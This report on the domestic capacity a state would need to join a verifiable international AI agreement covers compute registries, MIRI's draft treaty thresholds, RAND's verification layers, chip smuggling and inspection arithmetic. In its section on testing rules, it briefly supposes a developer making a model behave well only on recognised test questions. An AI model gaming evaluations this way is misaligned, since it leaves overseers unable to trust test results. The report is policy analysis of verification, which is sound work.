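# What a State Needs Before It Can Join a Verifiable AI Agreement

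## What is a verifiable AI agreement, and why does a member's own capacity matter?

A verifiable AI agreement is an agreement between states on how they develop or use artificial intelligence, designed so that members can check whether the others comply. Members might promise to test their most powerful models before releasing them, or to give notice before training a very large one. Arms control treaties have included such checks for decades. For AI, the checks have only been proposed, and the researchers designing them borrow heavily from arms control treaties, especially nuclear ones.

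Checking whether parties follow an agreement is usually called verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. These mechanisms fall well short of certainty, and how much confidence is enough is a political choice. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests, in which Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but seismologists set neither number. The treaty of that year did not ban underground tests.

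A state that limits its own AI while a rival carries on may end up at a strategic disadvantage, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. States therefore want proof that others are keeping to an agreement. But providing proof also carries risks. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, writes that states fear others will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies fear losing the ideas that keep them ahead. Harack thinks verification is difficult but possible.

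### Why most proposals start from chips

A developer makes an AI model by running very large amounts of data through it while a program adjusts the numbers inside. This process, from start to finish, is called a training run. It requires an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers do on AI chips, processors built for the task. They wire thousands of these chips together in data centres, which are buildings that provide the necessary power and cooling. The computing power that the chips supply is called compute.

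One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP in a training run is the usual measure of its size. (FLOPS, with a capital S, normally means operations per second and describes how fast a chip is.) The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they reach 40 per cent of that speed. Then 10,000 H100s running for 90 days perform

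10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Governments worry most about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Nobody knows how to check many rules about these models by inspecting the models themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, notes that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify, and that the techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are too weak to prove much to an outsider. The board therefore focuses on compute. Frontier models need a great deal of it, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large data centres are physical and use a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Chips can be counted, and a government can withhold them, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Chips also come from few suppliers, and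 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips.

That last figure means that somebody could count the chips as they leave the factory. It doesn't mean that anyone would know which country the chips are in years later, after they have changed owners. The argument from detectability also has a lower limit, because Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale use, by which they mean thousands of chips running for several months. They also warn that, under any rule about compute, a state can prove that a model took fewer than some number of operations, but somebody still has to work out separately whether staying under that number makes anyone safer.

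### Declarations, and the governments that make them

Inspectors cannot search a whole country, so they start by testing the state's declaration. This is the state's own account of what it has and what it is doing with it. Nuclear inspectors check whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what it says is true, and complete, meaning that it includes everything the state should have declared.

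Suppose a state declares two data centres, one with 4,000 AI chips and one with 1,000, and inspectors visit both and confirm the counts. If a third site with 3,000 chips is missing from the declaration, every entry is still correct, but the declaration is incomplete.

Baker and colleagues make much the same division for AI. A verifier has to confirm that a state's declarations about its use of compute are true, and that it has no undeclared uses, whether on spare capacity in a known data centre or in a hidden one. Completeness is harder to confirm because inspectors can't count chips unless they know where the chips are. Possible sources for that information include whistleblowers, staff interviews, satellite images, intelligence agencies, and records that a functioning state produces anyway, such as those of customs entries and electricity connections.

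Governments have a role because private companies own many of the chips, and states have a direct authority over companies that an international body lacks. In the reporting system that the UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines, a developer would notify its host government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. The compute provider, which rents out the chips, would check for that notice before granting access. Daley's imagined agreement between the United States and China works in a similar way. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that they could not alter undetected. A jointly run secretariat would compare those records with inventories of chips and ask for access when it found a discrepancy. This check requires both a law that produces the records and an inventory to compare them with.

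The office that does this work inside a member state is the national authority. It collects the data, reports to the international body and receives the inspectors. Better technology might one day take over some of its tasks. Scher and Thiergart argue that, in the meantime, giving inspectors more physical access to data centres can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet. This improves the prospects of an early agreement but is harder for a weak government, because somebody has to know where the data centre is, have the legal power to open it and send a person who understands what is inside. Even an honest government cannot accurately declare the chips on its territory if it has no record of them.

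### Willing, able and checkable

The word "compliance" often covers three different things: a state's willingness to keep the rules, its ability to keep them, and the ability of other states to find out whether it has. A state can have one of these without the others. A military power may keep every rule but bar inspectors from its data centres for fear of spies, so nobody can confirm that it complies. Another government may be willing to cheat, but its country may be so open that other states would notice within weeks. A third may intend to keep all its commitments but lack the laws, records or staff to carry them out at home.

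The remedy depends on which of these is the problem. Pressure and rewards may persuade a government that does not want to comply, but they do not help one that is unable to, which needs money, training or lighter duties. If nobody can check compliance, the remedy is inspection rights and technology that protects secrets. Harack describes a demonstration of such technology by the non-profit OpenMined, the company Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Each party could inspect the code that would run on the private data without having to show its own data to the others.

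People most easily overlook the case of a member that is honest but weak. For example, a member might have one known cluster, 2,000 chips at a national research centre, and an office of three people to handle its duties under the agreement. It declares the 2,000 chips, and inspectors count them and find everything in order. Meanwhile, a foreign company has leased an industrial building near a power station and filled it with 10,000 H100s. The chips arrived inside servers that customs officers recorded as ordinary computer equipment. The company rents them all to a developer in another member state who would rather not tell its own government about its next model. The agreement requires notice of any training run above 10^25 FLOP, and the developer's run passes that mark after 29 days at the speed calculated earlier.

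The host government in this story has good intentions and has made a correct declaration, yet the largest violation of the agreement is taking place on its territory. The details are invented, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists renting data centre capacity in other jurisdictions among the known ways around controls that depend on where chips are or where they were shipped. Daley, whose example has only two parties, concedes that a real system would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services.

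At full load, the chips in a cluster of this size would draw about 7 megawatts before any cooling, and the electricity company would certainly know about a customer that large. Whether the three people at the national authority ever learn of the cluster depends on whether the law obliges anyone to tell them, and on whether they would recognise what was being described. Much of a state's ability to comply depends on mundane things like reporting duties and staff knowledge.

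The host also risks being wrongly suspected, because a government that does not know the answer looks much like one that is hiding it. Baker and colleagues mention that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That is sensible when a state is cheating, but a ministry that cannot answer inspectors' questions because it has no files would fall under the same suspicion unless it could show that this was the reason.

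### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and wants to use it to reach an international agreement on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had floated the idea by September 2026, offering Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November Burnham gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and some content. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four "guardrails":

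- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

Only the guardrail on independent experts directly concerns outside checks, and those experts would check developers. The announcement includes no duty to declare chips, no inspectors and no way for one government to check another. It also leaves open whether the compact would be legally binding. More detail may follow, since the AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Even the checks on developers would rely on immature methods. The institute sees "significant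 limitations" in current safety techniques, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham also offered other countries the institute's capabilities and expertise, an early hint of how a state without its own testers might take part. Britain itself still lacks a dedicated AI law and plans to seek international agreement before introducing one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

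A binding treaty on AI already exists, but it has too few ratifications to take effect. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind and counts 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed one, by the European Union.

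Even if it entered into force, the convention would not be a verifiable agreement in the sense used here, because it does not provide for inspections. Parties report on themselves within two years of joining and periodically after that, and they meet to discuss progress. The convention excludes national defence, does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use, an exemption that would cover much frontier training. It does require domestic capacity, since each party must set up or name its own oversight body and ensure that the body has the "necessary powers, expertise and resources" for the job.

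The United States and China have not gone beyond talks on AI. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Six American technology companies signed a one-page safety pact at the White House that autumn. It provides for outside auditors, but it is a pledge by companies, not governments, and it names no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, 2026, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*).

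No AI agreement with binding international verification appears to be in force as of December 2026. The obligations a member would owe the others, and the domestic capacity it would need to meet them, therefore have to be inferred from researchers' draft agreements.

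## What would a member state have to be able to do?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft detailed enough to show what a member state's officials would do in an ordinary week. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, to end in catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft's fifteen articles are meant to prevent this, for decades if need be. No government has adopted the text, and Scher and colleagues describe many of its numbers as guesses, but its thresholds and deadlines make it possible to work out what a state would need.

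### What MIRI's draft asks of every party

The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Below the council, a Coalition Technical Body would collect declarations and coordinate inspections. Other states would join as ordinary parties.

Each party has to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, by itself or anyone in its jurisdiction. The limit for further training of an existing model is 10^23 FLOP. A developer needs permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The party reports the run before it starts, gives the technical body supervised access to all the code and data, and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. These limits are low compared with the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the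 frontier in mid-2025. At the chip speed the drafters assume, which is higher than the one used earlier, the 10,000 chips in the leased building would pass 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day.

The duties on chips begin at a much smaller scale than that building. A covered cluster is any connected or co-located set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, and three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed it. The threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running hard need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24, so an unmonitored cluster would be a slow way to break the ban.

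Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party must find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The party must update the register at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within the country, and the technical body must approve the move. Broken chips stay in the register until their destruction is certified.

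The first deadline looks unrealistic even by the draft's own timetable. The appendix has owners report every covered cluster by day 100 but allows two years to find the smallest ones. A register delivered on time would therefore probably be incomplete, and a state with weak records would have the most gaps to explain.

Several other duties also apply to every party, whatever its size:

- It trades AI chips only with the technical body's authorisation, and normally not with states outside the agreement.
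- It accepts continuous checks on how its declared clusters are used, and switches chips off if nobody can verify what they are doing.
- It bans or monitors research that would make training much cheaper, spread it over many small sites or produce better AI chips.
- It creates or empowers a domestic agency that knows the relevant researchers and can penalise them.
- It protects whistleblowers, and offers asylum to those from elsewhere.
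- It opens a suspected site within 24 hours when the council orders a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice. There can be 20 of these a year in one party's territory.
- If another party raises a concern, it acknowledges the message within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.

An office of three people could probably keep a short register up to date, but it would have trouble doing so in the same week as a challenge inspection and a five-day deadline.

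Ordinary parties pay nothing towards the coalition's regular budget, which the members of the Executive Council fund. A poor state would still have to cover its domestic costs, such as the new agency, the search for chips and any compensation to chip owners. An ordinary party also has little control over how large its task becomes. The council can amend the agreement without its consent, and the head of the technical body can immediately change the size of a covered cluster for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit. If the limit were lowered to that, a state that had just finished looking for clusters of 17 chips would have to search again for smaller ones.

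### What the methods of checking require from the host

Baker and colleagues start instead with ways to detect cheating. They divide the work into four checks: that declared computing happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known clusters did no other computing, and that there are no hidden clusters. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks by itself.

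Three layers rely on hardware. Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do, devices on the network could sample the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure things like power draw to check whether the declared work accounts for it. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies.

The hardware layers would require fairly little of a host government beyond letting the equipment in and keeping people from tampering with it, but they are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect the security features in current chips to have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture, and they estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Technicians can add external sensors and network devices to existing chips, which avoids some of that cost, but precise checks might require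 one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

The verification layers that rely on people could start much sooner than those that rely on technology, but they depend heavily on domestic institutions. A whistleblower programme works only if employees can meet inspectors regularly and keep their jobs afterwards. Few would come forward in a country where courts do not protect people from their employers or the security services. So for now, a state with weak institutions cannot count on technology to make up for them.

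Intelligence is the exception, because a state can rely on other states for it. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country without strong agencies could trust the United States to check on China, and China to check on the United States, since each has a strong incentive to do it well. This argument seems right for violations that either rival would want to expose. It would be less reassuring to a country that suspected both of overlooking something, or that was mainly worried about a neighbour neither was watching closely.

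The RAND paper also sets its threshold far higher than MIRI does, at thousands of chips used for several months. That difference matters more to a small country than the choice among the six layers. Many governments would have nothing to declare under RAND's threshold, but one good university with 17 chips could bring its government into the system under MIRI's.

What a state must be able to do also depends on the kind of agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares five families of agreement and assesses how well states could verify each one today and after five years of serious effort.

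| What states agree to do | Verifiable today? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge, such as findings about AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Same |
| Transfer resources, such as AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
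| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

MIRI's draft belongs mostly to the row on data centres, which is one reason it relies so heavily on on-site inspections. The transfer agreements are harder than they look because they put the burden of proof on the recipient. A country that receives chips has to convince the sender that nobody will use them against the sender, which requires secure buildings, good records and some control over who uses the machines. Poorer states are likely to be recipients, so even an agreement designed to benefit them would test their administrative capacity.

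Harack and colleagues also recommend steps that governments can take alone before any agreement exists. Governments should learn how their own AI industry works, develop tests for AI models and keep some of those tests secret, and avoid putting AI facilities next to sensitive military equipment. Where to put the facilities is mostly a planning decision, and keeping them away from such equipment would prevent many arguments when foreign inspectors arrive.

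### Why a testing rule takes different skills from a training cap

Checking a cap on training is mostly arithmetic. Fifty H100s running at top speed for 90 days, the longest allowed gap between two registers, perform about 8 × 10^23 operations. An official with no experience of language models can therefore tell from the chip count that this cluster did not break a limit of 10^24 in that time. Larger clusters need closer watching because somebody has to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running a finished one, but this doesn't require knowing what the model can do.

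An agreement might also require developers to test a frontier model before releasing it widely. For example, Baker and colleagues suggest testing whether a model would make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. If the risk were unmanageable, the developer would have to reduce it and pass further tests before release. To check compliance, somebody needs access to the model, tests that measure the right thing, and a way to run them without leaking the model or the questions. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is too much and confirm that the model customers later use is the one that passed. A dishonest developer might recognise the test questions and make the model behave well only on those.

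The abilities a state needs therefore depend on the rule. According to Baker and colleagues, a cap on how many chips a state may own requires only searching for hidden clusters, not checking how the chips are used. A testing rule requires expert judgement, which is scarce even in rich countries.

MIRI says it would have preferred to limit what models can do, but its draft agreement limits computing instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft does include model evaluations, but officials of the technical body run them, and the parties may receive only a summary of the results. An ordinary party would therefore need police, customs officers and record-keepers, but no testers. A milder agreement about testing might place no restrictions on university clusters and still be harder for a weak state to take part in as an equal, unless that state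 accepted someone else's test results.

### Who could do each job

The next table lists these duties. The draft assigns some of them. For the others, the last column is a judgement about who could plausibly carry them out.

| Duty | Ability it takes | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban oversized training runs and punish violations | A law that binds companies, and courts that apply it | The state |
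| Report medium-sized runs before they start | A legal duty on developers and data-centre owners to tell the government | The state collects reports; the international body and stronger members review them |
| Register covered clusters | Power to demand records and search buildings; staff who recognise AI hardware | The state, with sales records from chip makers and, for large sites, a stronger member's intelligence |
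| Give notice of chip transfers | Customs and licensing officers who know what they are looking at | The state; chip makers and the international body can follow new chips from the factory |
| Open a site within 24 hours | Legal power to enter private premises at short notice | The state opens it; inspectors come from outside |
| Monitor how chips are used | Technicians, sensors and trusted hardware | The international body or a stronger member; the chip maker for functions inside the chip |
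| Restrict research | An agency that knows the country's researchers and can penalise them | The state; the international body defines what is restricted |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employment law and a safe way to report | The state; the international body can run a second channel and other members can give asylum |
| Evaluate models | Expert testers, secure computers and access to the model | The international body or a stronger member |
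| Watch other members for cheating | Intelligence agencies | A stronger member |
| Fund the international body | Money | In MIRI's draft, the United States and China |

A member state can get most of the technical work from abroad, but it must supply the legal authority itself, at least while it remains in charge of its own territory. A foreign inspector can count the chips in a building but cannot fine the owner, seize the chips or order the electricity company to hand over its customer list. Scher and colleagues allow a government to call in outside help to locate its chips, but those helpers could do little without a law allowing them to enter the buildings.

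### Four kinds of state

A country with no covered clusters has an empty register, but it still has to persuade others that the register is complete, which a government cannot really do without a reporting law. The other requirements in MIRI's draft also apply. The country needs a research agency even if it has few AI researchers, and it must be able to open a site within 24 hours. The draft allows lighter checks for some sensitive facilities but, unlike nuclear safeguards, has no reduced terms for a whole state with little or no hardware. In return, the country gains the right to own AI chips under supervision and a presumption that it may buy them, which are useful only if it plans to buy some.

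A country that hosts foreign data centres knows where the chips are, since it probably approved the buildings and the power lines, but it may not know who is using them. The draft holds it responsible for any training run in its jurisdiction, so it must be able to get a description of the run, and access to the code and data, from a tenant whose staff and headquarters may be on another continent. To do this, it needs rental contracts and laws that make disclosure a condition of doing business. It does not have to understand the code itself, because the technical body and the inspectors review it.

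The host would also be the first suspect if a violation went unreported. Baker and colleagues suggest that a host government or cloud company could reasonably be expected to notice violations before an international inspector does, so failing to report one may indicate complicity. An honest but understaffed host that missed a violation would look guilty too, so an agreement that used this presumption would need some way to check what the host was able to see.

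Some countries matter mainly because chips pass through their ports and warehouses. The draft covers these countries only thinly. It requires the sending and receiving parties to agree the route, custody and receipt of an international transfer with the technical body, but gives transit countries no such role. Transit countries do have to give inspectors access to transport hubs and records. Even if they have no data centres, they most need to be able to recognise mislabelled servers full of AI chips. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and one million H100s have probably been smuggled into China already, a wide range that shows how poorly the smuggling has been tracked.

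A state that develops frontier models has nearly every ability in the table, but also the heaviest duties. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, so the draft would stop much of its industry's work. Inspectors might interview its researchers and place auditors inside its companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that tracking many of them may be feasible. The state's main difficulty is secrecy, because it has to show rivals enough to satisfy them without giving away its models or military work. If it is neither the United States nor China, inspectors from those two countries can refuse its training runs, but it cannot refuse theirs unless it wins a seat on the council.

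### Do small states matter?

States other than the United States and China would probably need these capabilities too, though there are reasons to focus on those two. They lead in AI, the draft puts them in charge, and two governments could negotiate far more quickly than 150. Most AI chips are also in relatively few facilities, and a country with one university cluster is not going to produce a frontier model next year.

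Scher and colleagues accept that the United States and China must come first but argue that the two are not enough on their own. By their estimate, if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped and nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. These rough figures from 2025 suggest that a two-country deal would delay other developers considerably longer than one country's restraint, but not indefinitely. A couple of years might be plenty for an agreement to notify each other of large training runs, but a halt lasting decades would need the rest of the world to take part.

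Chips and training can also move, as with the leased building, and this seems the stronger argument. Baker and colleagues warn that states hosting large amounts of computing power could misuse it themselves or rent it to a member of the agreement. Their suggested responses include export controls and energy policies that keep the hardware in cooperative countries. This would spare weakly governed states most of the duties by denying them the chips, which is a bad deal for a country that wants an AI industry. It also assumes that the controls work, but even the low end of the smuggling estimate would fill ten buildings of 10,000 chips each.

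How many countries the agreement has to cover depends on how many chips a dangerous training run takes, and that number has been falling. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips would need only about 120 after four years. Intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 chips from outside the country. Satellites are of little use for finding one with 120, so local officials would have to search for it, using sales records and the authority to inspect buildings. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to spread training over many distant sites with little loss of efficiency, in which case small data centres would need checking too.

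MIRI's draft tries to stop this decline by restricting the research behind it. If that worked, a country with a few dozen chips would remain a minor concern, but otherwise the agreement would come to depend on the places with the fewest inspectors. In either case, countries that already host large data centres or handle large shipments of chips cannot be left until later, however small they are.

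A member state would itself be much safer if it could find and shut down any superintelligence project on its territory. Article XII of the draft agreement lets parties act against anyone they credibly believe is building superintelligence, inside or outside the coalition. Sanctions and appeals to the UN Security Council would normally come first, but the article also allows cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. A government could therefore become the target of measures meant for a tenant it had never heard of in some leased building.

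## How would a state find and register its AI chips?

A government could search for suspicious buildings that might be secret data centres, or it could keep a record of every AI chip in the country and its location. Scher and Thiergart favour relying mainly on tracking chips, while also monitoring buildings. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are learning to train one model across many sites, so several ordinary buildings could replace one conspicuous one. Chips come from a handful of factories, so a government could start counting them there.

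A compute registry lists the AI chips on a state's territory, with their type, number, location, owner and transfers. Keeping one would be ordinary administrative work, a bit like registering aircraft, but AI chips are easier to hide because two AI servers fit in one cabinet.

### The law and the threshold

The registry has to start with a law, because without one the national authority cannot compel anyone to report. The law should require reports from whoever holds the chips as well as whoever owns them, since often one company provides the building, another owns the servers and a third rents them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a data project from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. A list of owners alone would therefore do little to identify who is training the most powerful models.

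Officials also need the power to demand sales, customs and electricity records, enter buildings and fine people who don't report. The law should protect the data, because a complete list of a country's AI chips, with addresses, would be useful to thieves and to a rival's military planners.

The law then has to define an AI chip, and Scher and colleagues admit that no clear boundary separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their draft therefore measures total computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each set at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Epoch AI uses the same unit but bases it on 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise and which an H100 does twice as fast. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but had no 8-bit mode would count as one H100-equivalent in the draft and half of one in Epoch AI's data. Twenty-four of these chips would total 24 H100-equivalents under the draft's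 definition, which is above its threshold of 16, but only 12 under Epoch AI's, so an agreement has to settle the definition before anyone counts chips.

Under the draft, chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a task, or have a connection between machines faster than 25 gigabits a second. Home and office internet lines are slower than that. An owner with 48 H100s could stay under the threshold by putting 16 in each of three buildings. The draft forbids splitting up chips to avoid the threshold, but officials cannot enforce that rule if they never hear about groups of 16.

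A state would be wise to set its own reporting threshold lower than the agreement's, perhaps at 8 H100-equivalents, and report to the coalition only the clusters the agreement covers. It would then already have the data if the coalition later lowered its threshold.

### What goes into an entry

The draft's register describes the chips themselves, down to their serial numbers and connections. A national authority would also want to know:

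- the legal owner, and the people who ultimately control the company
- who runs the building, and who can open it at short notice
- the main customers, if the owner rents out the chips
- the size of the electricity connection
- who sold the chips, when they arrived, and every later move

Ownership can be hard to establish. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, describes an importer that brought $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into South-East Asia between 2022 and 2025. The company's ownership is complex, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China. A small registry office would probably just record the name on such a company's form.

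Serial numbers are the most important part of the register because they let an official match each chip to its sales record, customs entry and, eventually, certificate of destruction. If the register has only totals, an owner who has secretly sold 500 chips can borrow 500 others for the day of the inspection.

Large cloud companies could report in bulk. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so their inventories would cover most of the world's chips. National authorities would spend most of their time on the remaining 29 per cent.

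Some of those owners would have a reason not to report their chips, because the draft lets the government move a small cluster into a larger monitored facility, where the owner would have to use it remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest paying people to bring in their chips, or offering cheap electricity, and they expect such payments to help most with the smallest clusters. A laboratory that has waited a year for its servers may still be reluctant to hand them over.

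### Comparing the list with other records

Owners who obey the law will report their chips. To find the rest, officials have to compare the register with records kept for other purposes.

Import records are an obvious place to look in the many countries that make no AI chips, since every chip there must have crossed the border. But the international customs codes for processors and computers don't separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs, as World Trade Atlas, a site that analyses trade data, explains. A country can add digits to those codes to create a category for AI servers, which would help with honest importers. It would not have helped with the servers in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), which somebody had falsely declared as electric components. At H100 prices, a shipment worth that much would hold nearly 400 chips.

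Two countries can also compare their records of the same trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such a comparison can expose a very large discrepancy even if one side's paperwork is false. It can't show where the chips are, and it works only if both countries publish or share their figures.

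A state could also trace chips forward from their makers' sales records. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of these records from chip makers and server builders. Epoch AI's experience with the public part of this data shows some of the problems. Makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips may not be running in a data centre until months later. The figures show who bought the chips but not which country they are in, and they leave out smuggled chips. Second-hand sales would be missing too.

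A government can demand better records than the public sees, but only from companies it has power over. Most states cannot compel Nvidia to share its records, so they would need to get them through the agreement or the American government. Scher and colleagues rate sales records as very useful to a national authority for finding clusters of 1,000 chips or more, but only somewhat useful for finding clusters of 100 or 16.

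### What sixteen H100s look like

Electricity records seem more promising because nobody can run a chip without power. How well they work depends on the size of the site, and the draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is small. Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so all 16 draw up to about 11 kilowatts. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a whole site uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, because the rest of the server, the network and the cooling need power too. That comes to about 22 kilowatts, about the same as one ordinary public electric-car charger in Europe.

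To see what such a cluster can do, assume, as before, that each chip delivers 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second. The time it needs to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft starts to require permission, is

10^22 ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days.

Reaching 10^24 FLOP, where the draft bans training altogether, takes a hundred times as long, or about five years. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, about a week and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips that reach 50 per cent of their top speed. Both sets of figures are reasonable, but a developer who could make 8-bit training work would reach the thresholds sooner.

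The next table repeats the calculation for larger clusters. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' ratings of how much satellite images help.

| H100s | Price | Power for the site | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Do satellites help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 22 kW | 18 days | 5 years | No |
| 100 | $3 million | 140 kW | 3 days | 10 months | No |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.4 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | Somewhat |
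| 10,000 | $310 million | 14 MW | 42 minutes | 3 days | Yes |

A site that draws 14 megawatts needs heavy electrical equipment, which the electricity company will have discussed with the customer long before the first server arrived. Most countries have few customers that large, so an official could go through the list in a week and visit any that looked odd. Scher and colleagues also suggest inspecting aluminium smelters to check that none has been converted into a data centre.

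Searching electricity records fails at 22 kilowatts. A university science building may use several hundred kilowatts, and its normal daily variation would hide two more servers. Steady power use through the night can suggest AI chips in constant use, but cold stores and telephone exchanges show the same pattern. A country has too many customers of this size to visit them all. Electricity records also miss chips that are switched off or still in their boxes.

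To find groups of fewer than about a thousand chips, officials depend on reports, sales records and people who know where the servers are, such as the technicians who install cooling systems. Scher and colleagues also suggest watching the repair trade and running sting operations in which police pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips.

### Visits, updates and disposal

Someone eventually has to visit each site. A visit settles most questions about a known site, because the racks and cooling are unmistakable from inside. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Inspectors can check a random sample of serial numbers instead of every one. Suppose a research centre has declared 2,000 chips and 100 of them are gone. An inspector who looks for 60 serial numbers picked at random from the register has about a 95 per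 cent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one chip missing. If only 10 are gone, the inspector has to check more than 500 to have the same chance.

This is a test of correctness only. No amount of checking at the research centre would turn up the leased building.

The register would also go out of date quickly. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). In a country that grew at that rate, capacity would rise by a third in 90 days, the longest interval the draft allows between updates. A quarter of the country's capacity would then be missing from the register when the next update was due. The draft's rule requiring 14 days' notice of transfers should catch most new arrivals if importers obey it. Chips that report their own location, an idea gaining support among American policymakers (Tavenner,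 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*), might eventually help keep addresses up to date.

The draft keeps a broken chip on the list until somebody certifies its destruction, because falsely reporting a working chip as broken would otherwise be the easiest way to hide it, and a skilled repairer can revive some chips that really are broken. The draft also bans the sale of salvaged parts without permission. Governments could buy broken chips cheaply to make sure they are destroyed.

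The first round of declarations is the hardest because they all arrive at once. Instead of one deadline, Scher and colleagues describe a staged start, in which states declare sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those above 10,000 within the following 30 days, and smaller ones later. A staged start suits a weak authority much better. They concede that it also gives a dishonest state more time to hide things.

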